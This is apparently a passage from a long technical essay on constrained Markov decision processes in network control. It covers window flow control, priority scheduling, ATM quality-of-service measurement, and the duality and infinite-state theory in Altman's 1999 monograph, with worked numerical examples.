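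Virtamo's *Window flow control* gives formulas for a path of M identical links in a row. If the path holds n packets, they leave at an average rate of nμ/(n + M − 1), where μ is the rate of one link. With four links of 100 packets per second each, the path delivers 25 packets per second when it holds one packet, 57 when it holds four and 80 when it holds twelve. The rate rises because fewer links are idle, but each packet also waits behind more packets.

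When the sender's own rate is also μ, the throughput and mean delay of the path are

throughput = Wμ/(W + M), mean delay = M/(M + 1) · (W + M)/μ.

With M = 1 these are the formulas for the example link. Virtamo's lecture notes instead use the window that maximises throughput divided by delay. This is practical because nobody has to specify a delay limit, and in this model it gives the simple rule W = M, but throughput is then always exactly half of μ. On the four-link path, the rule gives a window of 4 whatever delay a service can tolerate, which delivers 50 packets per second with a mean delay of 64 milliseconds. A voice service that can tolerate a mean of 100 milliseconds could use a window of 8, which delivers 66.7 packets per second at 96 milliseconds. A service that needs 40 milliseconds has to use a window of 1, which delivers only 20 packets per second. No window can meet a limit below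 40 milliseconds, since even a packet that meets no others needs 10 milliseconds at each of the four links.

Later work applied the same criterion to more general networks. *On the modeling and optimal flow control of the Jacksonian network* (1985) studies networks of exponential servers with random arrivals, where the controller rejects some packets. The best control is again a window. de Waal (1993), in *A Constrained Optimization Problem for a Processor Sharing Queue*, credits Robertazzi and Lazar with showing that the optimal window randomises in exactly one state. Bovopoulos and Lazar (1989), in *Load Balancing Algorithms for Jacksonian Networks with Acknowledgement Delays*, allowed for delayed acknowledgements and chose routes as well as windows. *Optimal flow control of multiclass queueing networks with partial information* (1990) has several classes of traffic and controllers that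 each observe only part of the network. It compares a limit on the whole network's delay with a limit on each user's delay, solves both problems by linear programming, and obtains windows in both.

Turning packets away makes a delay limit easier to meet. In the 33-millisecond example, the sender offers 100 packets per second and the network accepts 84.7, so about 15% never enter, and the limit doesn't apply to them. If the sender stores these packets and tries again later, its users wait longer than the 33 milliseconds that the network records. Only the throughput objective keeps the controller from refusing even more packets to reduce the measured delay.

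Engineers can also swap the objective and the limit. *On the tradeoff of average delay, average service cost, and average utility* (2015), a thesis on single-server queues, minimises mean delay subject to a floor on throughput, a cap on the average cost of service, or both. With a floor of 84.7 packets per second, the best policy for the example link is again the window with the 5/9 coin, which has the lowest delay at that throughput. *Delay-Optimal Probabilistic Scheduling with Arbitrary Arrival and Adaptive Transmission* (2017) minimises delay under a limit on average power, much like the router example with two power levels. A plot of the lowest achievable delay against power is a chain of straight segments. Each corner belongs to a non-randomised policy that transmits more as the queue passes a series of thresholds, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. If the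 power limit falls between two corners, the best policy therefore randomises only in that state.

*Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2022) uses the reverse of that problem to motivate a reinforcement learning algorithm. A wireless node must minimise power while keeping its mean queue length below a threshold, and the reliability of the radio channel is unknown. The paper cites Lazar's throughput problem as an earlier use of constrained MDPs in networks.

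### Whose packets go first

A window controls how much traffic enters a network. When several kinds of traffic share a link, the network also needs a rule for the order in which the link sends them. Telephone networks had little need for such a rule because, as Altman points out, all calls needed the same resources and performance. A network that carries voice, video and data has to meet different requirements on the same link.

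The classical answer assigns a cost cᵢ to each unit of time that a job of class i spends in the system. The *μc rule* is to serve the class with the largest product μᵢcᵢ among those present, where μᵢ is the rate at which the server completes jobs of class i. If jobs A and B are both waiting, serving A first makes B wait an extra 1/μ_A on average, at a cost of c_B/μ_A. Serving B first costs c_A/μ_B, so serving A first is better when μ_A c_A is larger than μ_B c_B. Suppose a short packet takes 1 millisecond and costs 1 per millisecond of waiting, while a long one takes 10 milliseconds and costs 5 per millisecond. The products are 1 and 0.5, so the short packet should go first. The long one then waits 1 millisecond at a total cost of 5, whereas the opposite order would make the short one wait 10 milliseconds at a total cost of 10.

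The μc rule gives a *static priority*, a fixed ranking of the classes that does not depend on how many jobs of each are waiting, so the lowest class can get very poor service. Nain and Ross (1986), in *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, protected one class by limiting its average queue length. In their model, several classes of customers compete for one server in discrete time. The objective is to minimise a weighted sum of the other classes' average queue lengths while keeping that of class 0 below a fixed bound. The best policy is a randomised modification of a static priority. De Waal summarises a related paper by Nain and Ross, in which streams of packets share one communication channel and the objective and limit apply to mean delays. The best policy there is a randomised modification of the μc rule.

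The form of these policies follows from the Lagrange multiplier λ, which weights each unit of time that a class 0 job spends in the system. Adding this term to the objective gives an unconstrained problem with c₀ = λ, which the μc rule solves. When λ is small, class 0 comes last. As λ increases, class 0 moves up the ranking one place at a time, passing class i when μ₀λ reaches μᵢcᵢ. At that value of λ, the rankings before and after the switch give the same objective value, and the server can mix them to bring class 0 exactly to its limit.

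A constructed example with three classes shows which jobs wait longer because of the protection. Jobs arrive at random, at average rates of 0.2 per unit of time for classes 0 and 1 and 0.3 for class 2, and the server completes one job of any class per unit of time. A class 1 job has a cost of 3 per unit of time and a class 2 job has a cost of 1, so class 1 always ranks above class 2.

| Place of class 0 | Mean class 0 jobs | Mean class 1 jobs | Mean class 2 jobs |
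|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.67 |

With a limit of 0.8 on class 0, the server mixes the first two rankings. Class 1 keeps the top place and its average doesn't change, while class 2's average rises from 0.75 to 1.28. Class 1 is affected only if the limit falls below 0.42, where the limit's shadow price jumps from 1 to 3.

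### Time sharing

Nain and Ross reduced the problem to finding one number, the randomisation factor, but this can still be difficult to calculate. As with the repair coin, tossing at every step does not mix the averages in proportion to the coin's probabilities, and here the two queues also influence each other. They calculated the factor for the case where the arrival processes are independent and geometrically distributed.

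Altman and Shwartz (1989), in *Optimal priority assignment*, avoided the difficulty with a *time-sharing* policy, which uses one fixed priority order for a while, then another, and so on, in proportions that a linear program determines. The policy is *nonstationary* because the class the server favours depends on the time as well as the queues. They also described the set of all average queue lengths a controller can achieve.

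The two-class version is easy to calculate. In another hypothetical system, jobs arrive at random at average rates of 0.3 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2. Service times are exponential with a mean of 1. Priority is *preemptive*, so a job of the favoured class interrupts a job of the other class, which resumes later.

The favoured class behaves as if the other did not exist. A queue with arrival rate λ and service rate 1 holds λ/(1 − λ) jobs on average, which gives 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 for class 1 when the server favours it and 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for class 2 when it favours that one. The total doesn't depend on the order, since all jobs take equally long on average and the server never idles while any are waiting. It is 0.7/0.3 = 2.333. Subtraction gives the other class:

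| Order | Mean class 1 jobs | Mean class 2 jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 first | 0.429 | 1.905 | 2.333 |
| Class 2 first | 1.667 | 0.667 | 2.333 |

Suppose the average for class 2 may not exceed 1.2 and the operator wants the class 1 queue to be as short as possible. Neither order does this well, because favouring class 1 puts the class 2 average far above the limit, and favouring class 2 makes it far lower than it needs to be.

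Let the server change its order only at moments when the system is empty, so that no backlog passes from one order to the next. A *busy cycle* runs from one such moment, when the last job leaves, to the next. It lasts 4.76 units of time on average under either order, because the server has the same amount of work to get through. The long-run averages are therefore weighted by the share of cycles. If α is the share in which class 2 has priority, the limit requires

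1.905 − α · (1.905 − 0.667) = 1.2,

so α is about 0.57. The class 1 average rises from 0.429 to 0.429 + 0.57 · 1.238, or about 1.13. The operator doesn't need a coin. Giving class 2 priority in four cycles out of every seven brings its average to 1.197, just inside the limit.

By Little's law, the mean delay of class 2 falls from 4.76 to 3 time units, and that of class 1 rises from 1.43 to about 3.8. If the server took jobs in order of arrival, both classes would have a mean delay of 3.33, and class 2 would average 1.33 jobs, still over the limit.

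Lowering the average number of class 2 jobs by one raises the average number of class 1 jobs by one, so the Lagrange multiplier is 1. The two changes are equal because the two classes have the same service rate. If class 1 jobs took half as long, lowering the class 2 average by one would raise the class 1 average by two.

Replacing the randomized policy with a fixed one matters much more for priorities than for the window. A sender that always uses a window of 5 loses less than 2% of its throughput, because neighbouring windows perform almost equally well. An operator who always gives class 2 priority makes the class 1 queue 47% longer than necessary, because there are only two priority orders and the server can achieve intermediate delays only by alternating between them.

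With more classes the calculation is still a small linear program. The unknowns are the shares of time for the possible priority orders, of which three classes have six and five classes have 120. Each order g has known average queue lengths. If C(g) is its main cost, D_k(g) is its k-th limited cost and α(g) is its share of time, the program is:

minimise Σ α(g) C(g), subject to Σ α(g) D_k(g) ≤ V_k for each k, with the shares non-negative and adding up to 1.

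The program has K + 1 rows, so by the same counting as before, the server needs to rotate among at most K + 1 orders. The queues can be infinitely long, but the program has no variables for their lengths.

### Limits on two kinds of work at a telephone exchange

de Waal studied a problem that combines admission with sharing. The processor in a telephone exchange handles call requests and also operator tasks such as testing and administration. It divides its capacity equally among all the jobs it has accepted. The exchange wants to complete as many call requests as possible, because they bring in revenue, subject to an upper limit on their mean time in the system and a lower limit on the throughput of operator tasks.

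Callers who wait too long give up, and de Waal explains that the limit on mean time keeps the fraction of calls lost this way small. The model itself does not include impatient callers. Even in a telephone exchange, an engineer could constrain mean time, which was convenient to calculate, in place of the loss that mattered.

De Waal considered policies with two thresholds, M₁ for calls and M₂ for operator tasks. The exchange rejects a new job if its class has reached its threshold. Raising M₁ lets in more calls, but it slows everything down and reduces the throughput of operator tasks. For a given M₂, the best M₁ is therefore the largest that respects both limits. Raising M₂ makes the limit on operator tasks easier to meet but the limit on call delay harder to meet, so the largest permitted M₁ first rises and then falls. De Waal proved that searching finitely many pairs is enough to find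 the best one.

Some combinations of limits have no solution. One can test for this by letting the exchange accept only one call at a time and raising M₂ until enough operator tasks get through. If calls are already too slow by then, no pair of thresholds will work. De Waal also discussed policies in which calls and tasks draw on a common pool of permits, so that each can use capacity the other leaves free, but he could not solve the constrained problem for these policies.

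### A "hard" limit on an average

Nain and Ross place what they call a "hard" constraint on the average queue length of class 0. It is hard in the sense that the controller must satisfy it however much this raises the other costs; with a weighted sum, it could trade them off. Because the constraint limits only the average, the actual queue can exceed the bound at any moment. In the two-class example, a policy can satisfy a limit of 1.2 even though class 2 averages 1.905 jobs during the 43% of cycles in which it comes last.

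The window behaves similarly. Under the 33-millisecond policy, 18% of the accepted packets enter an empty system and so are first in line, 18% enter in each of the second through fifth places, and the remaining 10% enter sixth. If the link sends packets in order of arrival, a packet that enters in k-th place has an expected delay of 10k milliseconds. The average over all accepted packets is exactly 33 milliseconds, but 46% of them enter in fourth place or later and have an expected delay of 40 milliseconds or more.

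## Where a network's cost figures come from

An operator can use a limit of 33 milliseconds on mean delay only if it can measure delay. In ATM networks, engineers did this using exact definitions of delay and loss written by committees. ATM carries all traffic in *cells*, packets with a fixed length of 53 bytes. The *Traffic Management Specification Version 4.0* (1996), from an industry group called the ATM Forum, defines a cell's delay as the time from when its first bit leaves the sender's equipment to when its last bit reaches the receiver's.

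### Delay, loss and blocking

To measure delay on a working connection, the network inserts maintenance cells among the user's cells. Each maintenance cell carries its departure time, which the receiver subtracts from the arrival time. ETSI's *ATM layer cell transfer performance for B-ISDN connection types* (1996), an interim European standard, notes that this requires synchronised clocks at the two ends. If the clocks are 2 milliseconds apart, every measured delay is wrong by 2 milliseconds. Alternatively, the receiver can send the cell back so that a single clock times the round trip. Both methods measure only a sample, and the results are reliable only if the traffic behaves the same way throughout the measurement.

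A switch can find its own share of the delay more easily by counting the cells in its queue. At the full line rate of a 155 Mbit/s link, each cell takes 2.73 microseconds to send, so a cell that joins a queue of 100 will wait 273 microseconds. The controller has this figure before the delay occurs, while it can still refuse the cell, whereas a time stamp gives the delay only afterwards. But the queue length doesn't account for delay at other switches on the path or travel time along the cable.

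The maintenance cells also carry a running count of the user cells sent, and the receiver measures loss by comparing it with its own count of cells received. If the sender has sent 1,000,000 cells and 999,990 have arrived, the loss ratio is 10 in a million. This method can undercount losses, because an error in a cell's address sometimes delivers it to the wrong connection. If three of the cells received are strays from other connections, the network has lost 13 of the user's cells, but the counts differ by only 10.

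Both standards count a cell as lost if it does not arrive within a maximum time, and ETSI left the value of that timeout for further study. The choice of timeout changes both the measured loss and the measured delay, even if the network performs identically. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cells take 5 milliseconds and the other ten take 60. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the loss is zero and the mean delay is 5.55 milliseconds. With a timeout of 50 milliseconds, the loss is 1% and the mean delay falls to 5 milliseconds, because the ten late cells no longer count toward the average.

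*Blocking* is the refusal of a whole call or connection for lack of capacity. An exchange that records the outcome of every attempt can calculate the fraction refused. Yang and Rouskas (2007), in *Optimal Wavelength Sharing Policies in OBS Networks Subject to QoS Constraints*, apply the same measure to an optical network that sends data in bursts of light and has no buffers to hold them. A burst is lost if every wavelength on its link is busy. The controller may also refuse a low-priority burst to keep a wavelength free for a more important one. They model this as a constrained MDP in which every refusal has a cost of 1, and they limit the long-run fraction of refused bursts in each guaranteed class.

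In their example, a link has 32 wavelengths, and the limits are 0.1% for the top class and 1% for the second. The best policy admits the top class whenever a wavelength is free. It gives the last free wavelength to a second-class burst with probability 0.121, and it admits ordinary traffic only when at most 23 wavelengths are busy.

Blocking is the easiest of these costs to observe because the controller itself refuses the calls, and the cost follows directly from the state and the action. But the record counts attempts rather than people, so a caller who gets through on the fifth try adds four refusals to it.

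### Who sets the limits

Altman contrasts ATM with the Internet, which offered only *best effort* service, where all users share the network's resources and each user's delay and losses increase as more people join. ATM also had best-effort services, alongside its quality-of-service contracts. Under the ATM Forum's specification, the user's equipment and the network negotiate a maximum delay, a maximum variation in delay and a loss ratio for each connection. Each switch on the path compares the requested loss ratio with the one it can support, and accepts or rejects the call. It also adds its own delay to a running total.

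The specification defines compliance with the user's traffic limits, such as a peak rate, using a *leaky bucket*, a counter that drains steadily and rises with each conforming cell. Suppose the contract allows one cell every 10 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 5 milliseconds. The counter falls by 1 per millisecond until it reaches zero. A cell conforms if the counter is at 5 or below when it arrives, and each conforming cell adds 10. The first cell arrives at time 0 and raises the counter to 10. A second arrives at 6 milliseconds, when the counter is at 4, and raises it to 14. A third arrives at 12 milliseconds, when the counter is at 8, so it does not conform. By 20 milliseconds the counter is back at zero, and the next cell conforms.

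These terms, agreed in advance, determine which losses count against the network. ETSI subtracts the non-conforming cells from both the cells lost and the cells sent. Suppose a user sends 1,000,000 cells, 1,000 of them break the contract, and 998,990 arrive. The raw loss is 1,010 cells, or about 0.1%, but the loss counted against the network is 10 cells out of 999,000, or about 0.001%.

The ATM Forum's specification does not set numerical targets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does so in its standard *B-ISDN ATM layer cell transfer performance* (2000). ITU calls these targets provisional, makes some of them depend on the service class the user selects, and divides each one among the countries an international connection crosses. Another of its recommendations, ITU (1999), allows for changes to its ATM targets as operators gain experience. The limits V_k in the constrained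 problem therefore came from negotiation and committee work, and engineers expected to adjust them. The ATM Forum's *Traffic Management Specification Version 4.1* (1999) retains the chapters on quality of service and traffic contracts, so these contracts were still current when Altman's monograph appeared.

### Four properties of a network cost

A lost cell fits the constrained model well because it has four separate properties.

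The controller can change how many cells the network loses, but not what counts as a lost cell, because that is defined before control begins. A committee chose the measurement points, and someone sets the timeout before the connection opens.

The network can observe an event, such as the loss of a cell, when it happens or shortly afterwards. A switch can add 1 to a counter when it drops a cell from a full buffer. The receiver has to wait for the timeout or the next maintenance cell to detect the loss, which is usually soon enough to adjust the policy.

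Occurrences can be added and averaged. The loss ratio weights every lost cell equally, so ten losses count ten times as much as one. The linear program over shares of time depends on this additivity.

Finally, some losses are tolerable. Hyman, Lazar and Pacifici (1991), in *Real-Time Scheduling with Quality of Service Constraints*, set limits by type of traffic. Video must not lose any packets to congestion and has a strict maximum delay. Voice may lose a small percentage of packets, which are not retransmitted. Data must arrive complete, but the sender can retransmit missing packets, so a loss only delays the data.

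An event can have some of these properties without the others. An exchange can define, record and count blocked emergency calls as easily as any other blocked calls, but few people would accept blocking 1% of them. Conversely, callers tolerate a little faint echo on the line, but a cell counter does not register it.

### Losses too rare to count

Even an event with all four properties can be too rare to measure in practice. A 155 Mbit/s link has 149.76 Mbit/s left for cells after framing overhead, or about 353,000 cells per second at 424 bits per cell. Suppose the operator wants to estimate a loss ratio of around 10⁻⁹. If losses are independent, an estimate based on n losses has a relative error of about 1/√n, so 100 losses give the ratio to within roughly 10%. Observing 100 losses takes 10¹¹ cells on average, which a full link carries in about 3.3 days.

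Assuming that losses are independent understates the error, because an overflowing buffer tends to drop several cells in quick succession. If losses come in bursts of ten, 100 losses amount to only ten separate events, and the error rises to about 32%. Waiting for 100 bursts would take 33 days, and the traffic would have to stay much the same throughout.

Checking whether the loss ratio is below a limit can be quicker than estimating the ratio itself. If a link carries three billion cells without losing any, which takes 2.4 hours, the operator can be 95% confident that the ratio is below 10⁻⁹, again assuming independent losses. But a link whose true ratio is half the limit would still fail this test 78% of the time, because it would lose at least one cell.

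A single user is in a much weaker position and cannot tell from one call whether the network is meeting a contracted loss ratio of 10⁻⁹. A 64 kbit/s voice call with 47 bytes of speech in each cell sends about 170 cells per second. At that loss ratio, the caller would lose on average one cell in every 68 days of continuous talk, and collecting 100 losses would take more than 18 years. The ATM Forum describes the network's commitments as probabilistic and only a first-order approximation, and holds that they can be evaluated only over the long term and over many connections with similar terms.

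Both standards also exclude the worst blocks of cells from the loss ratio. If too many cells in a block are lost or damaged, the block counts as "severely errored" and none of its cells enter the calculation. ETSI's reason is that bursts of failures would otherwise distort the figure. A one-second failure on a full link destroys about 353,000 cells, as many as a loss ratio of 10⁻⁹ would allow in 32 years. A separate ratio records the severely errored blocks, but it is not among the figures that the ATM Forum lets users negotiate. The loss ratio could therefore stay within the contract on a day when the user had an outage.

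A model avoids the wait. Given the transition probabilities, an engineer can calculate a loss ratio of 10⁻⁹ as easily as one of 10⁻², but the result is only as accurate as the model's description of the traffic. Hyman and colleagues modelled a voice call as periods of speech averaging 352 milliseconds, alternating with silences averaging 650 milliseconds. They had validated their traffic models against measurements on MAGNET II, an experimental network, but they still had to use simulation to find how many video, voice and data sources a link could carry while meeting every limit. A model that matches ordinary traffic may still be wrong about the rare occasions when many callers are active at once and fill a buffer, and checking this would take days of observation.

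### What an average leaves out

A limit on mean delay lets many packets wait longer than the limit. Suppose one link delivers every packet in 10 milliseconds, while another delivers 95% of them in 5 milliseconds and the rest in 105. Both have a mean delay of 10 milliseconds. For a voice call that can't use packets delayed by more than 50 milliseconds, the second link in effect loses one packet in twenty.

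The ATM Forum's "maximum" delay deals with this by limiting a *quantile*, a value that only a stated small share of cells may exceed. If that share is 1% and the value is 50 milliseconds, the first link passes and the second fails. This limit still fits the constrained model if the modeller assigns a cost of 1 to every cell that takes longer than 50 milliseconds and 0 to every other cell, and requires the average cost to stay below 0.01. At a single switch that sends cells in order of arrival, the controller can work out this cost in advance, since the queue length determines how long a new cell will wait.

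Unlike mean delays, quantiles do not add up exactly along a path of several switches, because a cell that waits a long time at one switch may wait only briefly at the next. The specification adds the switches' maximum delays as a worst-case estimate, so a network that relies on the sum may reject calls it could have carried.

The average also depends on whose delays it includes. To keep their network manageable, Hyman and colleagues defined quality of service for each class of traffic over the whole network, not for each call. Voice traffic as a whole can then meet its loss limit while a few calls do much worse. A limit for each call would protect those callers, but the controller would have to track every call separately.

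None of these measurements shows how a call sounds. When a cell is missing, the receiving equipment may insert a dummy cell to keep the rest of the speech in step. ETSI mentions filling it with ones, zeros or a copy of the previous cell, and leaves the choice for further study. The listener hears something different in each case, although the loss ratio is the same. The sound also depends on the pattern of losses. Ten voice cells lost one at a time over a minute leave ten gaps of about 6 milliseconds, while ten lost in a row leave a single gap of about 59 milliseconds. Hyman and colleagues therefore limit the average number of consecutive losses for voice as well as the percentage lost. The added limit is closer to what a listener would notice, though it is still based on counting packets.

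Engineers have to ask people how a call sounds. In a listening test, a panel rates samples of speech, commonly on a five-point scale from bad to excellent, and the average is the *mean opinion score*. Operators can't convene a panel for every call, so engineers also fit models to such ratings that predict the score from delay, loss and the speech coding method, or from the sound signal itself. A controller can use the predicted score as a cost, but the prediction may be poor for a kind of distortion that no panel has rated. Averaging ratings is also harder to justify than averaging cell losses, because a mean score of 3 could come from a panel that agreed the call was fair or from one in which half the listeners found it excellent and half found it bad.

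## What Altman's monograph does

Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz presented a paper on priority assignment with general constraints in October 1986, the same year Nain and Ross published their solution for a single protected class. Shwartz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) also lists a joint talk from 1987 on non-stationary policies and the adaptive control of queues. Altman finished his doctorate under Shwartz at the Technion in 1990. His thesis is titled *Controlled Markov chains under constraints* in the Technion's *Information about former students* (2009), but *Non-Stationary Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* in its thesis register, *PhD and MSc Theses*. Either title would suit his work with Shwartz, because they used non-stationary time-sharing policies to meet constraints.

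By 1993 Altman was at INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science, where he later became a director of research at Sophia Antipolis. His articles from these years cover much of the book's material. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) studies what happens as the time horizon or the number of states grows. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) sets out the discounted theory for infinitely many states and introduces finite-state approximations. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) develops the Lagrangian approach for costs that accumulate until a process ends.

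Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is 256 pages long. It appeared in a series on stochastic modelling whose editors included Shaler Stidham, who also wrote with Weber on the control of queues. After an introduction, the book has four chapters on finite models, seven on infinite models, and four on convergence and approximation.

The introduction begins with examples of constrained control problems. According to the publisher's description, such problems arise in many engineering fields, but the objectives it names are delay, loss and throughput. Only one application, a queue, has its own chapter. *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains with constraints* (Tidball, Lombardi et al., 2000), which Altman co-wrote, also places the model's applications in "telecommunications and other fields". Neither the publisher's description nor any chapter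 or section heading in the book mentions safety, though headings are weak evidence about the examples beneath them, and the older literature did include limits on equipment failure.

### Prices and the dual program

The finite part treats discounted costs first and long-run averages second. In both cases Altman starts from the linear program over occupation measures and then derives a second linear program, its *dual*, in which the unknowns are prices. The link between them is the *Lagrangian*,

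L(π, λ) = C(π) + Σ λ_k (D_k(π) − V_k), with every λ_k ≥ 0,

which charges a policy λ_k for each unit by which it exceeds the k-th limit and credits it for each unit by which it stays below.

Suppose that in the repair example the operator chooses a policy first, and then an inspector who wants L to be high sets the price. If the policy breaks the limit, the inspector can increase L without bound by raising the price. If the policy respects the limit, a positive price can only lower L or leave it unchanged, so the inspector can do no better than a price of zero, which makes L equal to the repair cost. An operator who foresees this will choose the cheapest policy within the limit, which costs 1.40.

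If the inspector announces the price first, then as before the operator never repairs at prices below 2, which gives L = 0.7λ, and always repairs at prices above 2, which gives L = 1.67 − 0.13λ. The inspector's best price is therefore 2, where L is again 1.40. In general, announcing the price first can't give the inspector more than the constrained optimum. Any shortfall is called a *duality gap*, and here it is zero. The optimal policy and the price of 2 form a *saddle point*, meaning that neither person gains by changing only their own choice.

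The gap closes only because the operator may randomise. An operator limited to one action for worn machines would have to repair every time, at 1.67, while the inspector's figure would still be 1.40.

For long-run averages in a unichain system, the dual program is:

maximise g − Σ λ_k V_k, subject to

g + h(s) ≤ c(s, a) + Σ λ_k d_k(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) for every pair (s, a), and λ_k ≥ 0.

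Here g is the average cost per period including the charges, and h(s) measures how much more the future costs from state s than from a reference state. These inequalities are the conditions of dynamic programming. For the machine, the solution is λ = 2, g = 2 and h(worn) − h(good) = 10. Being worn rather than good adds as much to future costs as a repair does, so the operator is indifferent between repairing the machine and continuing to run it. The objective is 2 − 2 × 0.30 = 1.40, as expected.

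### A queue with two controls

The finite part ends with a chapter on flow and service control in a single-server queue. Ma and Makowski (1987), in *Optimality results for a simple flow control problem*, had already used a constrained MDP and Lagrangian arguments to maximise the throughput of a discrete-time queue under a bound on its average length. Altman's chapter has two controls, one over arrivals and one over service. It goes from the Lagrangian back to the constrained problem, then covers the structure of the randomisation, its implementation, and coordination between the controllers.

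The router from the background section can illustrate these topics if it can also refuse new packets before its buffer is full, which gives it a second control. Its buffer, arrivals and power levels stay the same. (The numbers are invented and do not come from the book.) The router must keep the mean number of packets waiting as small as possible while using at most 0.93 units of power per slot and admitting at least 0.28 packets per slot, which means turning away no more than one in fifteen.

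The linear program has this solution:

| Packets waiting | What the router does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Admits new packets |
| 1 | Low power, admits |
| 2 | High power and admits (54.7%); high power and refuses (26.5%); low power and refuses (18.8%) |
| 3 | High power; the buffer is full |

The mean number waiting is 0.731, and both limits hold with equality. With two limits, the counting argument allows two extra actions, and both actions are in the same state.

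The multipliers turn the problem into an ordinary MDP whose cost in each slot is the number of packets waiting, plus 1.61 per unit of power, minus 12.35 per packet admitted. In the dual solution, the first packet in the buffer adds 8.26 to future costs, the second adds 12.10, and the third adds 13.35. The increments rise because a packet in a fuller buffer keeps the router busy longer and makes later refusals more likely.

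High power uses three more units than low power, which adds 3 × 1.61 = 4.84 to the cost of each slot. With one packet waiting, it would reduce future costs by only 3.77. With two packets waiting and new ones refused, the reduction is 0.4 × 12.10 = 4.84, which equals the added cost, and with three it is 5.34. The router therefore switches from low to high power as the queue grows, and the two power levels are equally good at the point where it switches.

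Whether the router should admit a packet depends on the power. Suppose two packets are waiting and another arrives. At high power, the router removes one of the first two from the buffer with probability 0.8, making the newcomer second; otherwise the newcomer is third. Its expected future cost is 0.8 × 12.10 + 0.2 × 13.35 = 12.35, the same as the reward for admitting it. At low power, the newcomer is more likely to be third, which raises its expected cost to 12.85, so the router should refuse it.

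If one device sets the power and another decides on admission, they therefore can't randomize independently. Even with the right overall frequencies, they would sometimes combine low power with admission. Throughput would fall to 0.2798, just below the limit, and the mean queue would rise to 0.732. The loss is under 0.1% in this router, so an engineer might accept it. The exact solution requires a signal between the devices. The transmitter can signal its chosen power to the admission device, which then refuses at low power and admits with probability 0.67 at high power.

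### Buffers without a fixed limit

A real buffer is finite, but queueing theorists often leave out the bound because the formulas become simpler and the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary size. The price is an infinite number of states. If the cost is the number of packets waiting, it also has no upper bound. (The publisher's description speaks of a "finite state space and unbounded costs", but with finitely many states and actions there is always a largest cost.)

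Altman and Shwartz's 1991 article on state-action frequencies gives a short example of how the linear program over shares of time can fail. In each period the system moves from state x to state x + 1 and incurs a cost of 1, as would a broken link whose buffer gains one packet per period. The average cost is 1. But the system spends only one period in each state, so the long-run share of every state is zero, and so is the sum of cost times share. The linear program cannot represent this system because the shares don't add up to 1.

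To rule this out, Altman and Shwartz use a condition called *tightness*. Roughly, for any share of time below 100%, say 99%, there must be a finite set of states where the system spends at least that share, however long it runs. For unbounded costs they also need *uniform integrability*, which stops very rare states from contributing a lasting part of the average. Suppose policy n holds n packets in the buffer for a share 1/n of the time and otherwise keeps it empty. The mean number of packets waiting is one under every such policy, but as n grows, the share of time spent at any particular length above zero vanishes, so in the limit the buffer is always empty.

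The article's positive results concern systems where every stationary policy leads the system, in finite expected time, into a single group of states to which it keeps returning. In these systems, stationary policies can produce every set of long-run frequencies that adds up to 1. If the frequencies of all policies are also tight and the costs are uniformly integrable, an engineer can search only stationary policies, as in the finite case. Altman and Shwartz also show that the long-run cost depends only on how often the controller eventually uses each action in each state, which allows for a controller that is still estimating its parameters.

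Discounting makes the problem milder. If a packet arrives with probability 0.3 in each slot and the link never transmits, the average queue length is infinite. Starting from an empty queue with β = 0.99, the normalised discounted length is only 29.7, because the discount weights shrink geometrically while the queue grows steadily.

### Costs bounded below, or a Lyapunov function

Altman's infinite part offers two frameworks for handling such models. One assumes that costs are *bounded below*, meaning that they never fall below some fixed number, though they may be arbitrarily high. The number of packets waiting satisfies this because it is never negative. A throughput requirement written as a negative cost also satisfies it, because a link can serve only a limited number of packets per slot.

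This works because longer queues can only raise a policy's average cost. If the mean number waiting may not exceed 3, the buffer can hold 100 or more packets at most 3% of the time, since otherwise those periods alone would push the mean above 3. Any policy that respects the limit therefore keeps the queue within a finite set of states most of the time. Even if the controller can switch the transmitter off for good, the limit excludes that policy, because the queue would grow forever and its average cost would be infinite.

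The assumption fails if long queues earn money. Suppose a storage company receives a fee of 1 per item per period, so the cost is −x when x items are in store. Each policy in the sequence above earns 1 on average, but the limiting shares correspond to an empty store, which earns nothing. A sequence of good policies can therefore lead to a bad one, and an optimal policy may not exist.

The other framework, which the book calls *contracting*, places the condition on the system instead of the costs. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, a positive function of the state whose value shrinks on average. In one common version, outside a finite set of states, the function's expected value in the next period is at most its present value times a fixed factor below 1. The function is *uniform* if this holds for every action.

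Take the original router with an unlimited buffer, no refusals, and w(x) = 1.25ˣ. At low power with at least one packet waiting, the queue shrinks with probability 0.28 and grows with probability 0.18, so the expected value of w is multiplied by

0.28/1.25 + 0.54 + 0.18 × 1.25 = 0.989.

At high power the factor is 0.903. Whatever the controller does, w therefore falls by at least 1.1% per slot on average while the buffer holds packets. When the buffer is empty, w rises by 7.5% on average because a packet may arrive. These changes must balance over the long run, so w averages at most about 7.8. With 40 packets in the buffer, w is 1.25⁴⁰, or about 7,500, so the buffer holds 40 or more packets at most about 0.1% of the time, even under the worst policy.

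The costs can now be negative without bound, as with the storage fee, provided that their size grows slowly enough compared with w. But every policy must be stable. If the controller could switch the transmitter off, it could let the queue grow forever, and no such Lyapunov function would exist. An engineer would therefore need to assume that costs are bounded below if some policies were unstable, and would need the Lyapunov function if long queues earned rewards.

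Both frameworks also apply to total costs. A discounted cost is a special case, because β = 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance after each slot that the system shuts down. Another example is a packet that incurs delay and other costs at each link until it reaches its destination. A later paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria*, extends the linear program for total costs to such routing problems. It assumes that every cost is strictly positive, so a packet that circled forever would have an infinite total cost.

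### A policy with room to spare

In infinite models, the absence of a duality gap must be proved. Altman's 1998 article proves it for total costs under suitable conditions, and derives a dual for the linear program that he had already shown to give optimal values and stationary policies. The article also gives a linear program for *mixed* policies, in which the decision-maker picks a fixed rule at random at the start and then follows it, as the repair operator did with a single toss on the first day.

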